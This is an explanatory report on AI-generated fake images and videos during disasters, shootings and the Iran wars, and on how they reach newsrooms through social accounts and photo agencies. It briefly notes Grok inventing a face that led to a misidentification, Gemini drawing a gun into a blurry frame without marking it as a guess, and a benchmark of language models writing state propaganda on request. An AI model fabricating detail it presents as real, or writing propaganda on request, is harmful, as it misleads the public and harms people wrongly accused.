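The best documented case of the year is the magnitude 7.1 earthquake in Kumamoto, Japan, on 28 July. That night someone posted on X that they had been buried alive and needed rescue. The post drew more than 300,000 views, but the address in it did not exist, according to the Japanese broadcaster NHK, cited in 설 (2026), *외국인이 폭발물 설치했다"⋯日 구마모토 강진에 '가짜뉴스' 확산*. X has since suspended the account. On YouTube, AI videos made to look like television news about an explosion at a shopping centre drew tens of thousands of views. Other users reposted footage of a shopping centre from a 2024 earthquake, or blamed the explosion on foreigners. The most viewed of these posts, with 3.4 million views, was a map made without AI, whose author claimed to have predicted the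 earthquake.

Fakes can also hurt a disaster's survivors. News On Japan's *Fake Images of Kumamoto Earthquake Spread Online* reports that somebody apparently used AI to alter a press photograph of Masayoshi, a resident of the town of Hikawa, who said it felt like an insult to everyone in his area. Ziegler (2026) describes in *Japans Präfekturen schließen sich im Kampf gegen Falschmeldungen nach Katastrophen zusammen* how Japanese prefectures have since agreed to work together against false reports after disasters.

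In August, during wildfires in British Columbia, YouTube users posted realistic AI videos of the province's firefighters. The wildfire service called the videos "troubling" and told people to rely on government sources and established news outlets. Premier David Eby acknowledged that false material spreads quickly when there are no official photographs or videos. *B.C. wildfires being exploited by bad actors, Russian operatives, profiteers* (Daflos, 2026) also reports that one researcher suspected Russian involvement in posts contrasting aid to Ukraine with money for water bombers, though he said only that the posts warranted investigation. Canadian researchers considered profit the main motive.

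### Attacks and shootings

After an attack, people want to know who did it and who suffered, so forgers focus on images of the attackers and victims. On 14 December 2025, gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event on Bondi Beach in Sydney. They also wounded Arsen Ostrovsky, an Israeli lawyer, in the head. He photographed himself covered in blood, and a friend posted the picture within hours. By late the next night, a Russian site called Pravda had published an AI image of a smiling man who resembled Ostrovsky having fake blood painted on, along with a screenshot from an AI detector that rated the image "100 per cent human".

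Journalists at Australia's ABC found Google's watermark in the image (Taouk, Workman and Hair, 2025, *Racist and antisemitic false information spreads online following Bondi Beach terrorism attack*). Ostrovsky's clothes and bloodstains in the image also differed from those in live television footage. One post of the image received more than 41,000 likes on X (Full Fact, 2025, *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online*). Ostrovsky wrote that he saw the pictures while staff were preparing him for surgery. Nobody has publicly identified who made the image.

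In a lower-tech fabrication from Bondi, someone registered a website on the day of the attack and used it to credit an invented "Edward Crabtree" with disarming a gunman. The man who actually did so was Ahmed Al Ahmed, a tobacconist from a Syrian family. AI videos also attributed invented statements to the state premier, Chris Minns, according to AAP's *Fake hero and AI lies*.

After shootings in the United States, social media users have often tried to identify the gunman themselves. When the FBI published pictures of the man it suspected of killing the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, users sharpened them with AI. TheBlaze's *AI chatbots share blame for confusion in wake of Charlie Kirk shooting* reports that a sheriff's office in Utah reposted one of the sharpened pictures before correcting itself. According to DW, the man police then arrested did not look like the sharpened face,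 and some users concluded that the FBI had caught the wrong person.

An invented face can also lead people to identify the wrong person. After a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026, people asked Grok, X's chatbot, to remove his mask. Grok invented a face, and users attached the name of a Missouri gun-shop owner to it. He told PolitiFact he had never been to Minnesota. In August, a manipulated image of the gunman at an Idaho restaurant spread in the same way, and PolitiFact (2026) found that it did not match his photograph.

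### How a phone became a gun

On 24 January 2026, also in Minneapolis, federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old nurse. The Department of Homeland Security said he had approached officers with a handgun. According to The New York Times' *False Posts and Altered Images Distort Views of Minnesota Shooting* (2026), authenticated videos show him holding a phone. They also show one agent taking an undrawn pistol from him before another agent shot him.

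One of those videos, filmed by a bystander, is dark and blurry at 1 minute 3 seconds. Someone used AI to sharpen a still from that moment, and in the sharpened version Pretti seems to be holding a gun.

The original is blurry because each pixel stores one colour, roughly the average of everything it covers. A phone in a man's hand may fill only a small patch of pixels, and movement and video compression blur it further. Details finer than a pixel are not in the frame, so no software can recover them from it.

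Suppose someone enlarges the patch eight times in each direction, so that every original pixel becomes 64. Ordinary enlargement fills the space by blending neighbouring colours, which produces a bigger blur. A generative tool fills it with the kind of detail it has learned from a vast number of sharp photographs, producing a crisp picture that roughly fits the blurry one.

Many sharp pictures can fit the same blurry one. A black phone and a small pistol, each half hidden by a fist, can blur into much the same dark patch. The tool draws one of them without marking it as a guess. *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026) reports that Google's watermark identified the tool as Gemini. A gun is a plausible guess in a scene full of armed men, though nobody outside Google can say exactly why Gemini drew one.

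Such tools can redraw the whole picture, including parts nobody asked about. Sarah Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, laid the original frame over the AI version for Lead Stories. Her comparison, with others by PolitiFact and Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026), gives these differences:

| In the original video | In the AI version |
|---|---|
| A phone in Pretti's hand | An object resembling a handgun |
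| A kneeling agent, badly blurred | An agent with no head and no hands |
| An indistinct hand of another agent | A clear hand with a wedding ring, where the kneeling agent's head should be |
| The bottom of a boot | A lump of ice or rock |
| A road covered with dirt and snow | Bare, grainy asphalt |

The ring shows the danger as clearly as the missing head does, because a viewer who doesn't notice that the head is missing would take the ring as a sign of a good camera. With blur, people can at least see where the information runs out, and sharpening hides this from them. The only way to learn more about the object was to look at other frames and other people's videos. Fact-checkers did this and established that an agent in a grey coat had already disarmed Pretti by then.

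Raymond "Tony" Thomas, a retired US general, posted an AI-altered image of Alex Pretti's killing on X without a caption, in reply to statements by Trump officials. Some users took it as proof that Pretti had been armed. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, displayed it in the Senate while condemning the killing, and his office later said that staff had not realised it had been edited, according to SpaceDaily's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026). People on both sides used the image, which made it awkward to correct. Forensics specialist Hany Farid said that anyone who calls it fake can seem to be defending the agents, as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo* (2026) reports.

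The *Times* found another image altered with Gemini, in which an agent's gun had vanished. A Facebook page posted an "AI enhanced" video of Pretti's pistol going off in an agent's hand, with a muzzle flash and smoke that are not in the original. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) argues that the video should be labeled "AI-generated". That seems correct, because the added flash would change who appeared to have fired first.

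### Effects on rescue and aid

The clearest recorded effect on a public service followed a magnitude 3.3 earthquake that shook Lancashire, England, late on 3 December 2025 and did no reported damage. Somebody then posted a picture of a railway bridge in Lancaster with its side torn open. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, stopped trains for about an hour and a half while staff inspected the bridge, delaying 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), written by the law firm CMS two weeks later, reports that the image's origin was still unverified and that nobody had opened a formal investigation.

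According to Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), the rail minister, Lord Hendy, told Parliament that Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report. It is hard to see what else it could have done, since a ninety-minute delay is far less harmful than a train on a broken bridge. For the same reason, a prankster could probably cause the same disruption again.

There is less evidence of harm to rescue work. False pleas for help confused rescuers after the 2024 earthquake on Japan's Noto peninsula, but they were written messages, as was the "buried alive" post from Kumamoto. Nobody appears to have documented an AI-generated picture causing a death or sending a rescue team to the wrong place. Amy McGovern, a meteorologist at the University of Oklahoma, predicted to AFP during Melissa that fake content would "eventually" lead to deaths. Officials in Fannin County, Georgia,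 warned after floods in November 2026 that AI misinformation was complicating the recovery, according to The Atlanta Focal's *Fannin County Officials Warn of AI-Driven Misinformation During Catastrophic Flood Recovery* (2026).

There is better evidence that rumours interfere with aid. Barr's *As Trump pushes false FEMA claims, officials warn of 'extremely damaging' impacts* (2024) reports that a FEMA official said after Helene that conspiracy theories were stopping people from registering for help. In one North Carolina county, police arrested a man for allegedly threatening FEMA workers, and armed deputies guarded the staff who helped survivors with their forms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Misinformation is turning American disasters into toxic battlegrounds* (2024). On Maui, a rumour that FEMA would seize the homes of people who applied for aid revived memories of colonisation. These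 rumours were about money, land and the government, and none of them depended on images.

Scams are the other common worry. The Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, warned after Hurricane Helene that people were using AI to make fake storm-relief images, according to Audacy's *AI 'deepfakes' of Hurricane Helene victims circulate on social media*. How much money donors lost to these scams is unknown.

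Many of the people who most needed help after Helene never saw this material. An official in North Carolina said that most people in the disaster area had no access to social media for the first few days, according to NOTUS's *Misinformation Has Complicated Hurricane Relief. Aid Is Getting Through Anyway* (2024). Aid workers there found that mistrust usually faded once they met survivors in person.

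## Who makes these fakes, and what do they gain?

Fact-checkers can often show that a picture is false without learning who made it. Attributing a fake to a person or organisation takes evidence that outsiders rarely have, such as login records and payment details. The known makers fall into five groups: covert state operators, state media and officials who publish under their own names, people who earn money from views, partisans, and artists or jokers whose work others pass off as news. One account can belong to several groups, and investigators often have to guess the motive.

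### Covert state operations

A covert operation hides its sponsor so that its claims seem to come from ordinary people or independent reporters. It usually uses groups of fake accounts that post the same material and repost one another. One of the firmer attributions concerns PRISONBREAK, a network that focused on the June 2025 war. Citizen Lab (2025), a research group at the University of Toronto, judged that an Israeli government body or a close contractor most likely ran it.

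The most quoted evidence on Iran comes from Cyabra, the firm The Decoder cited for the finding that most AI fakes served Iran. Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) covers X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first week of the 2026 war. Cyabra found more than 37,000 posts promoting Iran's version of events, with over 145 million views, 72% of them on TikTok. Many posts showed invented Iranian strikes or Iranian copies of the American B-2 bomber. Others claimed that the United States had bombed decoys painted on a runway.

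Cyabra gathered only posts that promoted Iran's side, so its total does not measure what share of all fakes favoured Iran.

The evidence that Iran organised the posting is also mixed. Cyabra found the same videos and nearly the same captions on many accounts, and bursts of activity such as 1,053 posts at 07:00 UTC on 5 March. People were clearly copying from one another or from a common source, but engagement farmers also copy popular posts. Cyabra linked the activity to Tehran largely because it used messages and a hashtag from campaigns Cyabra had tied to Iran in 2024, but any sympathiser could use those. It classed 19% of the accounts as inauthentic and credited them with about 18 million "potential" views, which suggests that most of the 145 million views went to accounts it did not consider fake.

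A second Cyabra investigation followed 47 accounts until 23 March. They posted invented scenes of American military funerals, soldiers in distress and grieving children, and drew over 40 million views. One had built a following with humorous AI clips of children before it switched to the war and gained 17 million views. Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* calls the account a sleeper agent, but an engagement farmer moving to a more popular subject would look the same. Cyabra sells tools to detect such campaigns, so it has a commercial incentive to find them.

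ISD drew a more cautious conclusion from similar evidence. Its *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) describes two networks of about 20 X accounts each, which it named BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War. Their posts drew more than a billion views in the first month of the war. At least 80% of each network's reposts came from its own members, so somebody was almost certainly coordinating them. Iranian embassies in South Africa and Australia shared BRICS4CLICKS posts, as did a Russian diplomat. ISD nevertheless found no further sign of state backing and could not tell whether the operators were motivated by money or by a cause.

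Iran probably ran some of the covert activity. PolitiFact reported in March that Iran had used inauthentic accounts as well as state channels, and the country has a long record of such campaigns. Nobody has shown how much of the fake material was Iran's own work.

Language models have made it easy for any state to write propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models by asking them to write social media posts promoting claims from outlets linked to Russia, China and Iran. The share of responses that neither repeated nor strengthened the claim ranged from 9.3% to 91.0%, depending on the model. An operator can choose the most compliant one. The test covered only text, so it doesn't show how readily image generators would produce similar material.

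### State media, embassies and officials

When a government outlet posts a fake under its own name, readers know who published it but may not know who made it. The *Tehran Times* posted what it called a satellite picture of a destroyed American radar in Qatar, which drew almost a million views, according to the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026). The picture was a Google Earth image that someone had altered with AI. The newspaper gained apparent proof of a victory, and it could have blamed a supplier if challenged.

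State outlets seem to repeat more fakes than they invent. Lahiri (2026) reported for Euronews that NewsGuard identified 18 false war claims by Iran in the first week of the war. Molden, Hay and Suheimat (2026) report in *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* that NewsGuard's list of false claims about the war, from all sources, had grown to 169 by 13 November, but only a handful had originated with Iranian state media. They suggest that the bombing may have damaged the state's capacity to produce propaganda. Another explanation is that Iranian editors had little need to make fakes because strangers were supplying them for free.

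### Propaganda that nobody is meant to believe

Much of Iran's AI material was openly artificial. Iranian accounts posted Lego-style animations, music videos and obvious deepfakes that mocked President Trump. Emerson Brooking of DFRLab told the Reuters Institute that the Lego videos were the real innovation of the war, because they were novel enough to keep people watching a story for several minutes. The White House instead combined real strike footage with clips from *Top Gun*, *Braveheart* and the video game *Wii Sports*.

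Viewers don't mistake a cartoon of a plastic general for a photograph, so a fact-checker has no picture to debunk, but the story the cartoon tells may still be false. Iranian state messaging held that the United States had started the war to distract from the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and a cartoon can convey that claim as well as a speech can. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch worries that presenting war as a game makes civilian deaths seem less real.

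ISD concluded that the two X networks aimed to amuse people rather than deceive them. That fits the jokes but not the rest of their output, which included unlabelled AI footage of captured American soldiers and downed jets. Even a label leaves some doubt about the purpose, because viewers can easily miss it under a realistic video. Lego figures, by contrast, are obviously artificial. An account called "News Now" posted a labelled AI video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv that drew more than 11 million views.

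### People paid by views

On 4 March 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that the company had found a man in Pakistan running 31 accounts that posted AI war videos. According to Tress, in *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant*, all 31 had been hacked and were renamed "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February. The bombing began on 28 February. The man may have been preparing for a war he expected, or he may have renamed the accounts within hours of the first strikes, since morning on 28 February in Tehran is still the evening of 27 February in California.

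X can see where people log in, so Bier's statement deserves more weight than an outsider's inference, but his post gave neither the account names nor the evidence. He also said that nearly everyone posting such fakes wanted money and had no apparent political motive. That explanation suited X, which had just announced a payment rule to deal with the problem. Still, X had also caught "IDF Girl" accounts, named after the Israeli army and run from Pakistan, and ThePrint reported that Pakistani users were imitating both Iranian and Israeli accounts, which they probably would not have done if they cared who won.

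Getting paid by X at that time took four steps, according to X's *Creator Revenue Sharing* and X's *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026):

1. The user bought a Premium subscription, which also supplies the blue tick, and collected at least 500 followers with verified accounts and 5 million views in three months.
2. The user connected a payment account and passed an identity check.
3. X counted views of the user's posts by Premium subscribers in their home feeds, and gave more weight to subscribers on dearer plans. Replies had mattered more under earlier versions of the scheme.
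4. X paid out every two weeks, provided the user had earned at least $30.

X does not publish how much it pays per view, but some creators have shared their earnings. Protos' *X keeps 99% of ad revenue from most creator payouts* quotes one who earned 7 cents per thousand views and another whose figures work out to about 2.5 cents. Influencer Marketing Hub's *X (Twitter) Ads Revenue Sharing* describes a creator who had reached 5 million views and received a first payout of $125.43, which is also about 2.5 cents per thousand if the payment covered all of them. These rates may be too low for the Iran war, because they come from earlier versions of the scheme and X more than doubled the total it shares with creators in early 2026.

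The table applies both rates to some audiences from that war. The figure for a single fake is the average view count of 11 AI posts with published Community Notes, which together had over 36 million views in a sample by Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026, *Briefing*). "Times of Iran News", the main account in Verified4War, had changed its name 69 times.

| Audience | Views | At 2.5 cents per thousand | At 7 cents per thousand |
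|---|---|---|---|
| The minimum to qualify, over three months | 5 million | $125 | $350 |
| One fake with a Community Note | 3.3 million | $80 | $230 |
| Average BRICS4CLICKS account, one month | 34 million | $840 | $2,350 |
| "Times of Iran News", one month | 148 million | $3,700 | $10,400 |

These are estimates of what accounts with such audiences could have earned, and nobody has published what they were actually paid. One successful clip earns little, so an operator makes a living by running many accounts or by keeping one popular for weeks. That may be why the man in Pakistan had 31 accounts.

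X may not have been able to pay some of these operators, which complicates this account of the motive. Pakistan is not on X's list of countries where its payment processor can send money, at least in the version published after August 2026. Neither are Iraq, Lebanon, Syria or Yemen, which ISD lists among the places where the BRICS4CLICKS accounts seemed to be. The operators may have used payment accounts elsewhere or hidden their real location. They may also have had another source of income, such as selling accounts that had gained a following.

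A crisis raises the return on a fake because its audience grows while the cost of making it stays the same. The Decoder notes that modern tools can produce a convincing war scene for little or no money, so a maker loses little when many fakes fail. One TikTok account in Cyabra's first study posted 44 pieces of disinformation and drew 3.3 million views, 2.9 million of them from a single video. Copying someone else's fake costs even less. War also brings in viewers who do not follow the account, because X's feed recommends posts from strangers. In one month, an average BRICS4CLICKS account gained nearly seven times the audience needed over three months to qualify for payment. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) argues that payment by engagement also encourages people to publish before checking, or without checking at all.

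Every account in Silverman and Mantzarlis's sample that received a published note had a blue tick, which is one of several conditions for payment. Some of these users were already well off, including the American businessman Grant Cardone, who shared an AI video of the Burj Khalifa on fire and ignored Bier's invitation to label it.

X closed this payment scheme in September 2026. The replacement requires only 500,000 home-feed views in 90 days, but all of them must come from verified users. X's *Original Content Rewards Program* also rules out payment for copied or misleading posts and for posts with a published Community Note. X's rates can't be used to estimate what people earned on TikTok, where Cyabra counted most of the views.

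### Partisans, artists and jokers

Partisans make or share fakes to help a side they already support. Supporters of both Israel and Iran did so during the June 2025 war, and some fake videos of strikes on Tel Aviv still carried the watermark of Google's Veo. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the uploaders probably forgot about the watermarks. A professional operation would be less likely to make that mistake, so a watermark is weak evidence that the uploader was an amateur. Investigators can usually name who posted such a clip but not who generated it.

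People who spread these fakes often have both conviction and a financial motive. Jackson Hinkle, an American commentator whose false posts about wars have drawn millions of views, disclosed in August 2023 that X had paid him $1,693 from advertising. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that paying subscribers brought him at least $3,000 a month, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk's X fuels monetisation of wartime misinformation* (2024). On that estimate, losing the advertising money would have cost him less than half of his income from X.

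Some people who share fakes think their accuracy doesn't matter. Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur for the Palestinians, posted an AI image of dead Iranian schoolgirls after the real strike on Minab. According to Tress, she defended it by saying, "It could be a painting or a blank image." But viewers take an invented photograph, unlike a painting, as a record of what happened.

Artists and jokers are the easiest makers to identify because they usually post under their own account names and want the credit. People presented an AI picture of a crater as the result of a strike in June 2025, but Factnameh traced it to an art account that had published it before the war. Punishing the artist in such a case would be unfair and would not stop the person who wrote the false caption.

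### Whom the fakes favoured

Better evidence than Cyabra's shows that most fakes about the two Iran wars favoured Iran. After the June 2025 war, the Israel Internet Association examined the work of fact-checking organisations in 23 countries, with those in Jordan, France, India and Turkey among the most active, according to Iran International's *Disinformation during June war favored Tehran, Israeli think tank says* (2025). The Jerusalem Post, describing what appears to be the same study, reports that 72% of the false items mainly served Iran and 24% could have served Israel. About a fifth of the items were AI-generated, and 90% of those served Iran. Molden and colleagues also describe NewsGuard's 169 claims about the 2026 war as overwhelmingly pro-Iranian.

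The association is Israeli and NewsGuard is American, but the association relied on fact-checkers with no common allegiance, and its findings agree with NewsGuard's. The balance may be different in Persian-language posts. ASL19's *AI is Shaping The Online Narrative Around the War* (2026) found invented military incidents in posts both supporting and opposing the government, along with fabricated speeches and appearances by the new supreme leader.

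These figures show which side a fake flattered, which is weak evidence of who made it. Someone paid for views could have chosen to show burning Israeli cities for the money. Many people around the world wanted to see Israel hit, but real pictures of damage there were scarce, whereas the American and Israeli armed forces were already publishing real footage of their own strikes.

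## How does a fake get from an unknown account into the news?

A picture from an unknown account usually becomes news only after a more reputable source repeats it. In 2022 hackers skipped that step by breaking into a Ukrainian television channel to air a fake. In June 2025 the BBC and the *New York Times* used a fake video of an air strike on a Tehran prison that had first appeared on an anonymous X account. In early 2026 newsrooms in Germany and the Netherlands published AI-generated pictures supplied by their usual photo agencies.

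### The Evin Prison video

Evin Prison is notorious for its treatment of political prisoners and also holds foreign and dual nationals whom Iran uses as bargaining chips. Israel bombed it on 23 June 2025, the day before the ceasefire that ended the June war. Iranian authorities put the death toll at 80.

*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues, 2025), Citizen Lab's report on the PRISONBREAK network, compares the timing of the network's posts with that of the strikes. It uses strike times that Human Rights Watch worked out from satellite imagery, heat readings, informed sources and the first videos and reports online. All times below are Tehran time.

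| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes begin |
| 11:52 | A PRISONBREAK account refers to an explosion at Evin, the network's first post on the subject |
| 12:05 | Another PRISONBREAK account, @KarNiloufar, posts a video of the prison gate blowing up |
| 12:06 | An ordinary user posts the first aftermath footage that Citizen Lab could find on X |
| 12:09 | A PRISONBREAK account claims to have heard the blasts; @TelAviv_Tehran, an account with an AI-generated presenter, posts an AI video of the prison burning |
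| 12:18 | The strikes end |
| 12:36 | The network starts urging people to go to the prison and free the inmates |
| About 13:05 | Gideon Sa'ar, Israel's foreign minister, shares the video of the gate |

Someone searching X for pictures at 12:05 would have found little besides the forgery, a six-second black-and-white clip that looks like security camera footage of the main entrance. The format suits a forger because viewers expect such footage to be blurred and colourless, and the blur hides mistakes.

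The network had little audience of its own. Its posts telling people to go to Evin, some of which said the area was now safe, drew almost no response. One exception was a second video from @KarNiloufar, which mixed AI imagery with apparently real footage of guards abusing detainees and reached 46,000 views. No crowd freed the prisoners, and Iranian security forces took control of the site that afternoon.

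The operators tried to look more popular than they were by reposting one another and posting in X Communities, which are user-run discussion groups. Three of these were for opponents of the Iranian government and had between 2,900 and 6,700 members each. Another, with 17,600 members, was for people to follow one another back. The operators may also have bought engagement. Fittarelli and colleagues examined 83 accounts that had reposted one @TelAviv_Tehran post, and 70 of them looked like accounts that repost for money. All 70 had also shared PRISONBREAK posts.

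They also tried to attract journalists. Their accounts tagged BBC Persian, Voice of America's Persian service and the exile channels Iran International and Manoto. On 16 June @KarNiloufar posted a screenshot of a supposed BBC Persian article about officials fleeing Iran, and claimed that the BBC had deleted it within five minutes, which would explain why nobody could find it. The BBC told Citizen Lab that it had never published the article. The network later made two fake BBC news videos, one of which included the Evin clip.

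The clip's breakthrough came when Sa'ar posted it, about an hour after @KarNiloufar had. His message said that Iran had ignored warnings to stop targeting civilians and included the words "Viva la libertad, carajo!" Citizen Lab reported in October 2025 that he had never retracted the post. It is not known how the video reached him, or whether editors took it from his post or found it elsewhere.

Many news organisations showed or cited the video, including the BBC, the *New York Times* and the German public broadcaster ARD. All three had deleted it and added disclaimers by 27 June, when DW, Germany's international broadcaster, published its own fact-check. BBC Persian called the clip fabricated.

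### The photograph behind the video

DW found a photograph of the gate that was probably used to make the video. It had appeared in a Persian-language Voice of America article in May 2023 and seemed to come from an X post that January. In both the photograph and the video, the same tiles are missing to the left of the entrance and the same bare shrubs stand in the lower right corner.

The tiles prove little on their own, since the prison may never have replaced them. The shrubs are much better evidence. They have no leaves in the video, but Israel bombed the prison in late June, and Iranian agencies' pictures of the damage show trees and bushes in full leaf. The 2023 photograph was taken in winter, which explains why the shrubs are bare.

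Someone could have turned the photograph into the clip with an image-to-video generator, a type of AI tool. The user supplies a still picture, usually with a description of what should happen next, and the software generates the frames that follow. The video starts almost exactly as the picture looked, so it keeps whatever the picture showed, including the season.

Hany Farid thought this was the most likely explanation when he examined the clip the day after the strike. He could not be certain, because heavy compression had destroyed much of the fine detail that forensic software relies on. The change from colour to black and white also made the original photograph harder to find with a reverse image search. DW concluded that the video was "probably" AI-generated, and the evidence for that comes more from the shrubs than from any software.

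Using a genuine photograph also made the fake harder for a good editor to detect. A standard check on such footage is to compare it with known pictures of the place, and this fake would have matched them closely because the forger had started from a real one.

### Who ran the network?

The evidence that PRISONBREAK's accounts were fake and coordinated is strong. The operators created nearly all of the 50 or so accounts in 2023 but published 99.5% of their posts after January 2025. About half the accounts had registered with email addresses that appeared to share one obscure domain. At least three-quarters of the posts came from X's website, although most people use X on a phone, and posting followed a Middle Eastern working day.

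Who employed the operators is less certain. Fittarelli and colleagues at Citizen Lab assessed ten items of evidence using a method from intelligence work called analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the rival explanations and marks whether each item fits each one, conflicts with it or is unclear. Items that fit every explanation equally, such as the network's good Persian, do not help the analyst choose between them.

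| Explanation | Stated likelihood | Items that fit | Unclear | Items that conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An Israeli agency, or a contractor working for one | High | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| An agency of the US government | Medium-high | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Another government | Low | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The evidence against US responsibility was the network's resemblance to other campaigns for regime change in Iran that investigators had attributed to Israel. A third government would have struggled to know about the strikes in advance, and it had less reason to promote friendship between Israelis and Iranians, as @TelAviv_Tehran did. Citizen Lab says it cannot attribute the network conclusively without data that X holds. X had not replied to its message when the report was published two days later.

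"High" and "medium-high" rank the explanations but cannot be probabilities, because two rival explanations cannot both be more likely than not. The list of rivals also includes only three governments, although an Iranian exile group might equally want a revolt and write good Persian.

Fittarelli and colleagues think the operators knew that the strike was coming, because the video appeared while bombs were reportedly still falling. But it appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and in that time a practised operator could have found the photograph, run it through a generator and posted the result. Fittarelli and colleagues accept that a professional group might have managed this without advance notice but consider it less likely.

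Two details suggest advance knowledge of the strikes. Israel did hit the gate, and the forger apparently chose it before aftermath footage was circulating on X, though it was also the obvious part of a prison to choose, since outsiders can photograph it. The second video is harder to explain as improvisation, because it was professionally edited and appeared within an hour of the last strike.

Sa'ar's repost, which Citizen Lab counts as evidence of Israeli involvement, is weaker evidence than it appears. The clip had been public for an hour, and a minister who knew that his air force had just bombed Evin had good reason to believe it was real. Israeli involvement still seems the best explanation, mainly because of the network's behaviour over several months, but the Evin video alone would not establish it.

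### SalamPix

An editor who would never use an image from an anonymous account may accept the same image from a photo agency, because she pays the agency partly to check it. In early 2026, a set of fakes got into European news this way.

The pictures came from SalamPix, an Iranian agency that supplied them to Abaca Press, an established French agency. Abaca passed them on to three German picture services (dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago) and to ANP, the largest news agency in the Netherlands. From there they reached newsrooms. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* lists ten German outlets affected, including *Der Spiegel*, *Die Zeit*, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Stern* and DW. In the Netherlands, the broadcaster RTL Nieuws used three of the pictures on its website and app.

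*Der Spiegel* sent five suspicious pictures to Neuramancer, a German image forensics company. Neuramancer judged three of them likely to be AI-generated: an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier, a portrait of Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba, and a picture of an embassy building in Niger. The fourth, of an explosion in Tehran, contained traces of Flux 2, an AI image generator. The fifth, of Iranian schoolgirls, showed no sign of AI.

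DW then searched its own archive and found others. One seemed to show smoke rising behind yellow cars after a missile strike on Tehran, but the writing on a wall was in no real language, the building's windows bulged, and the cars matched no existing model. Another, captioned as Iranian security forces firing at protesters on 8 January 2026, showed a gunman in black whose shoes had different shapes. Finding these flaws takes no special software, but a viewer has to zoom in, and apparently nobody had.

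How the fakes entered SalamPix's stock is only partly clear. According to The Decoder, an Iranian photographer admitted passing on pictures from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards without labelling them. Abaca's chief executive, Jean-Michel Psaila, said SalamPix had worked sloppily, but he had an interest in blaming SalamPix because Abaca had distributed the pictures.

SalamPix's stock probably mixed state propaganda with fakes made for sale. The carrier and the portrait would fit Iranian propaganda, but the Revolutionary Guards gained nothing from a picture of security forces shooting at protesters. DW also found signs of AI in a SalamPix picture of Iranians confronting security forces in the city of Mahabad in November 2022. An agency that sells pictures has a commercial reason to supply whatever foreign editors want, and in January 2026 they wanted pictures of the protests.

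### Why each buyer trusted the last

Agencies handle far more pictures than anyone could inspect. ANP takes in about 60,000 a day from 129 partner agencies, according to picture-industry consultant Paul Melcher on the website Kaptur. DW has received an average of 140,000 agency pictures a day since the start of 2026. Looking at each of DW's pictures for ten seconds would take about 390 hours a day, or a full working day for 49 people.

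Agencies therefore check a supplier once, when they sign it up, and treat everything it sends afterwards as checked. The photographer vouches for the picture, the first agency vouches for the photographer, the second agency vouches for the first, and the news outlet relies on the second. Melcher argues that this spreads responsibility well, because a fake would have to get past every checkpoint.

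Several companies catch more fakes than one only if they check independently. Suppose four companies each examine a picture and each catches nine fakes out of ten, on different grounds. One fake in 10,000 then reaches the reader. If only the first company examines the picture and the other three trust its judgement, one in ten gets through. In the SalamPix case, even the first company checked only the supplier, so once the supplier was unreliable, no working check was left.

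*Der Spiegel* received SalamPix material through three German services. Seeing the same picture in three catalogues may have reassured editors, although all three copies came from Abaca. The credit line on the aircraft carrier picture, "SalamPix / ABACAPRESS / picture alliance", showed the route.

German law encourages this trust. Under a principle called "agency privilege" (*Agenturprivileg*), a publisher that runs material from a recognised news agency without checking it is generally not liable if the material turns out to be false. According to Kaptur, German courts developed this principle over about fifty years, and it is not in any statute. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld it, reasoning that the press could not report fully and quickly if it had to verify every item itself.

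The privilege ends as soon as the publisher has a concrete reason to doubt the material. Publishers must also act quickly when an agency withdraws something, and take more care when a report could badly damage someone's reputation. A picture of a burning street contains no accusation against an identifiable person, so it gets less scrutiny under this rule than a story about a politician would.

The principle makes most sense when an agency's own journalists have seen the evidence, and less sense when the agency resells a picture that a partner bought from another partner. The law cannot be the main explanation, because RTL Nieuws, a Dutch newsroom, made the same mistake. Habit and lack of time seem to matter more.

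The volume of pictures excuses the agencies more than the newsrooms. DW had to check only the pictures it published, which must be a small fraction of 140,000 a day. Germany's association of picture suppliers, the BVPA, made a similar point after the affair. According to its *Vertrauen in visuelle Informationen sichern* (2026), agencies check a picture's origin, metadata and plausibility, while picture desks remain responsible for verifying it and deciding whether to publish. The newsrooms had evidently assumed that verification was part of what they were buying, and neither they nor the agencies zoomed in on the shoes.

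### How the fakes came to light

The Belgian news agency Belga raised the first doubts and alerted ANP, which then ran its own checks on the pictures' metadata and content. In early March ANP removed about 1,000 pictures of Iran supplied by SalamPix from its database, though it suspected only some of them were fake.

ANP then warned RTL Nieuws, which removed its three pictures and published an explanation naming them. *Der Spiegel* followed with its own investigation, and dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago blocked SalamPix. Many agencies also sent clients "kill notices", which are instructions to remove a picture from publication. DW took down every SalamPix image and added a correction to each article.

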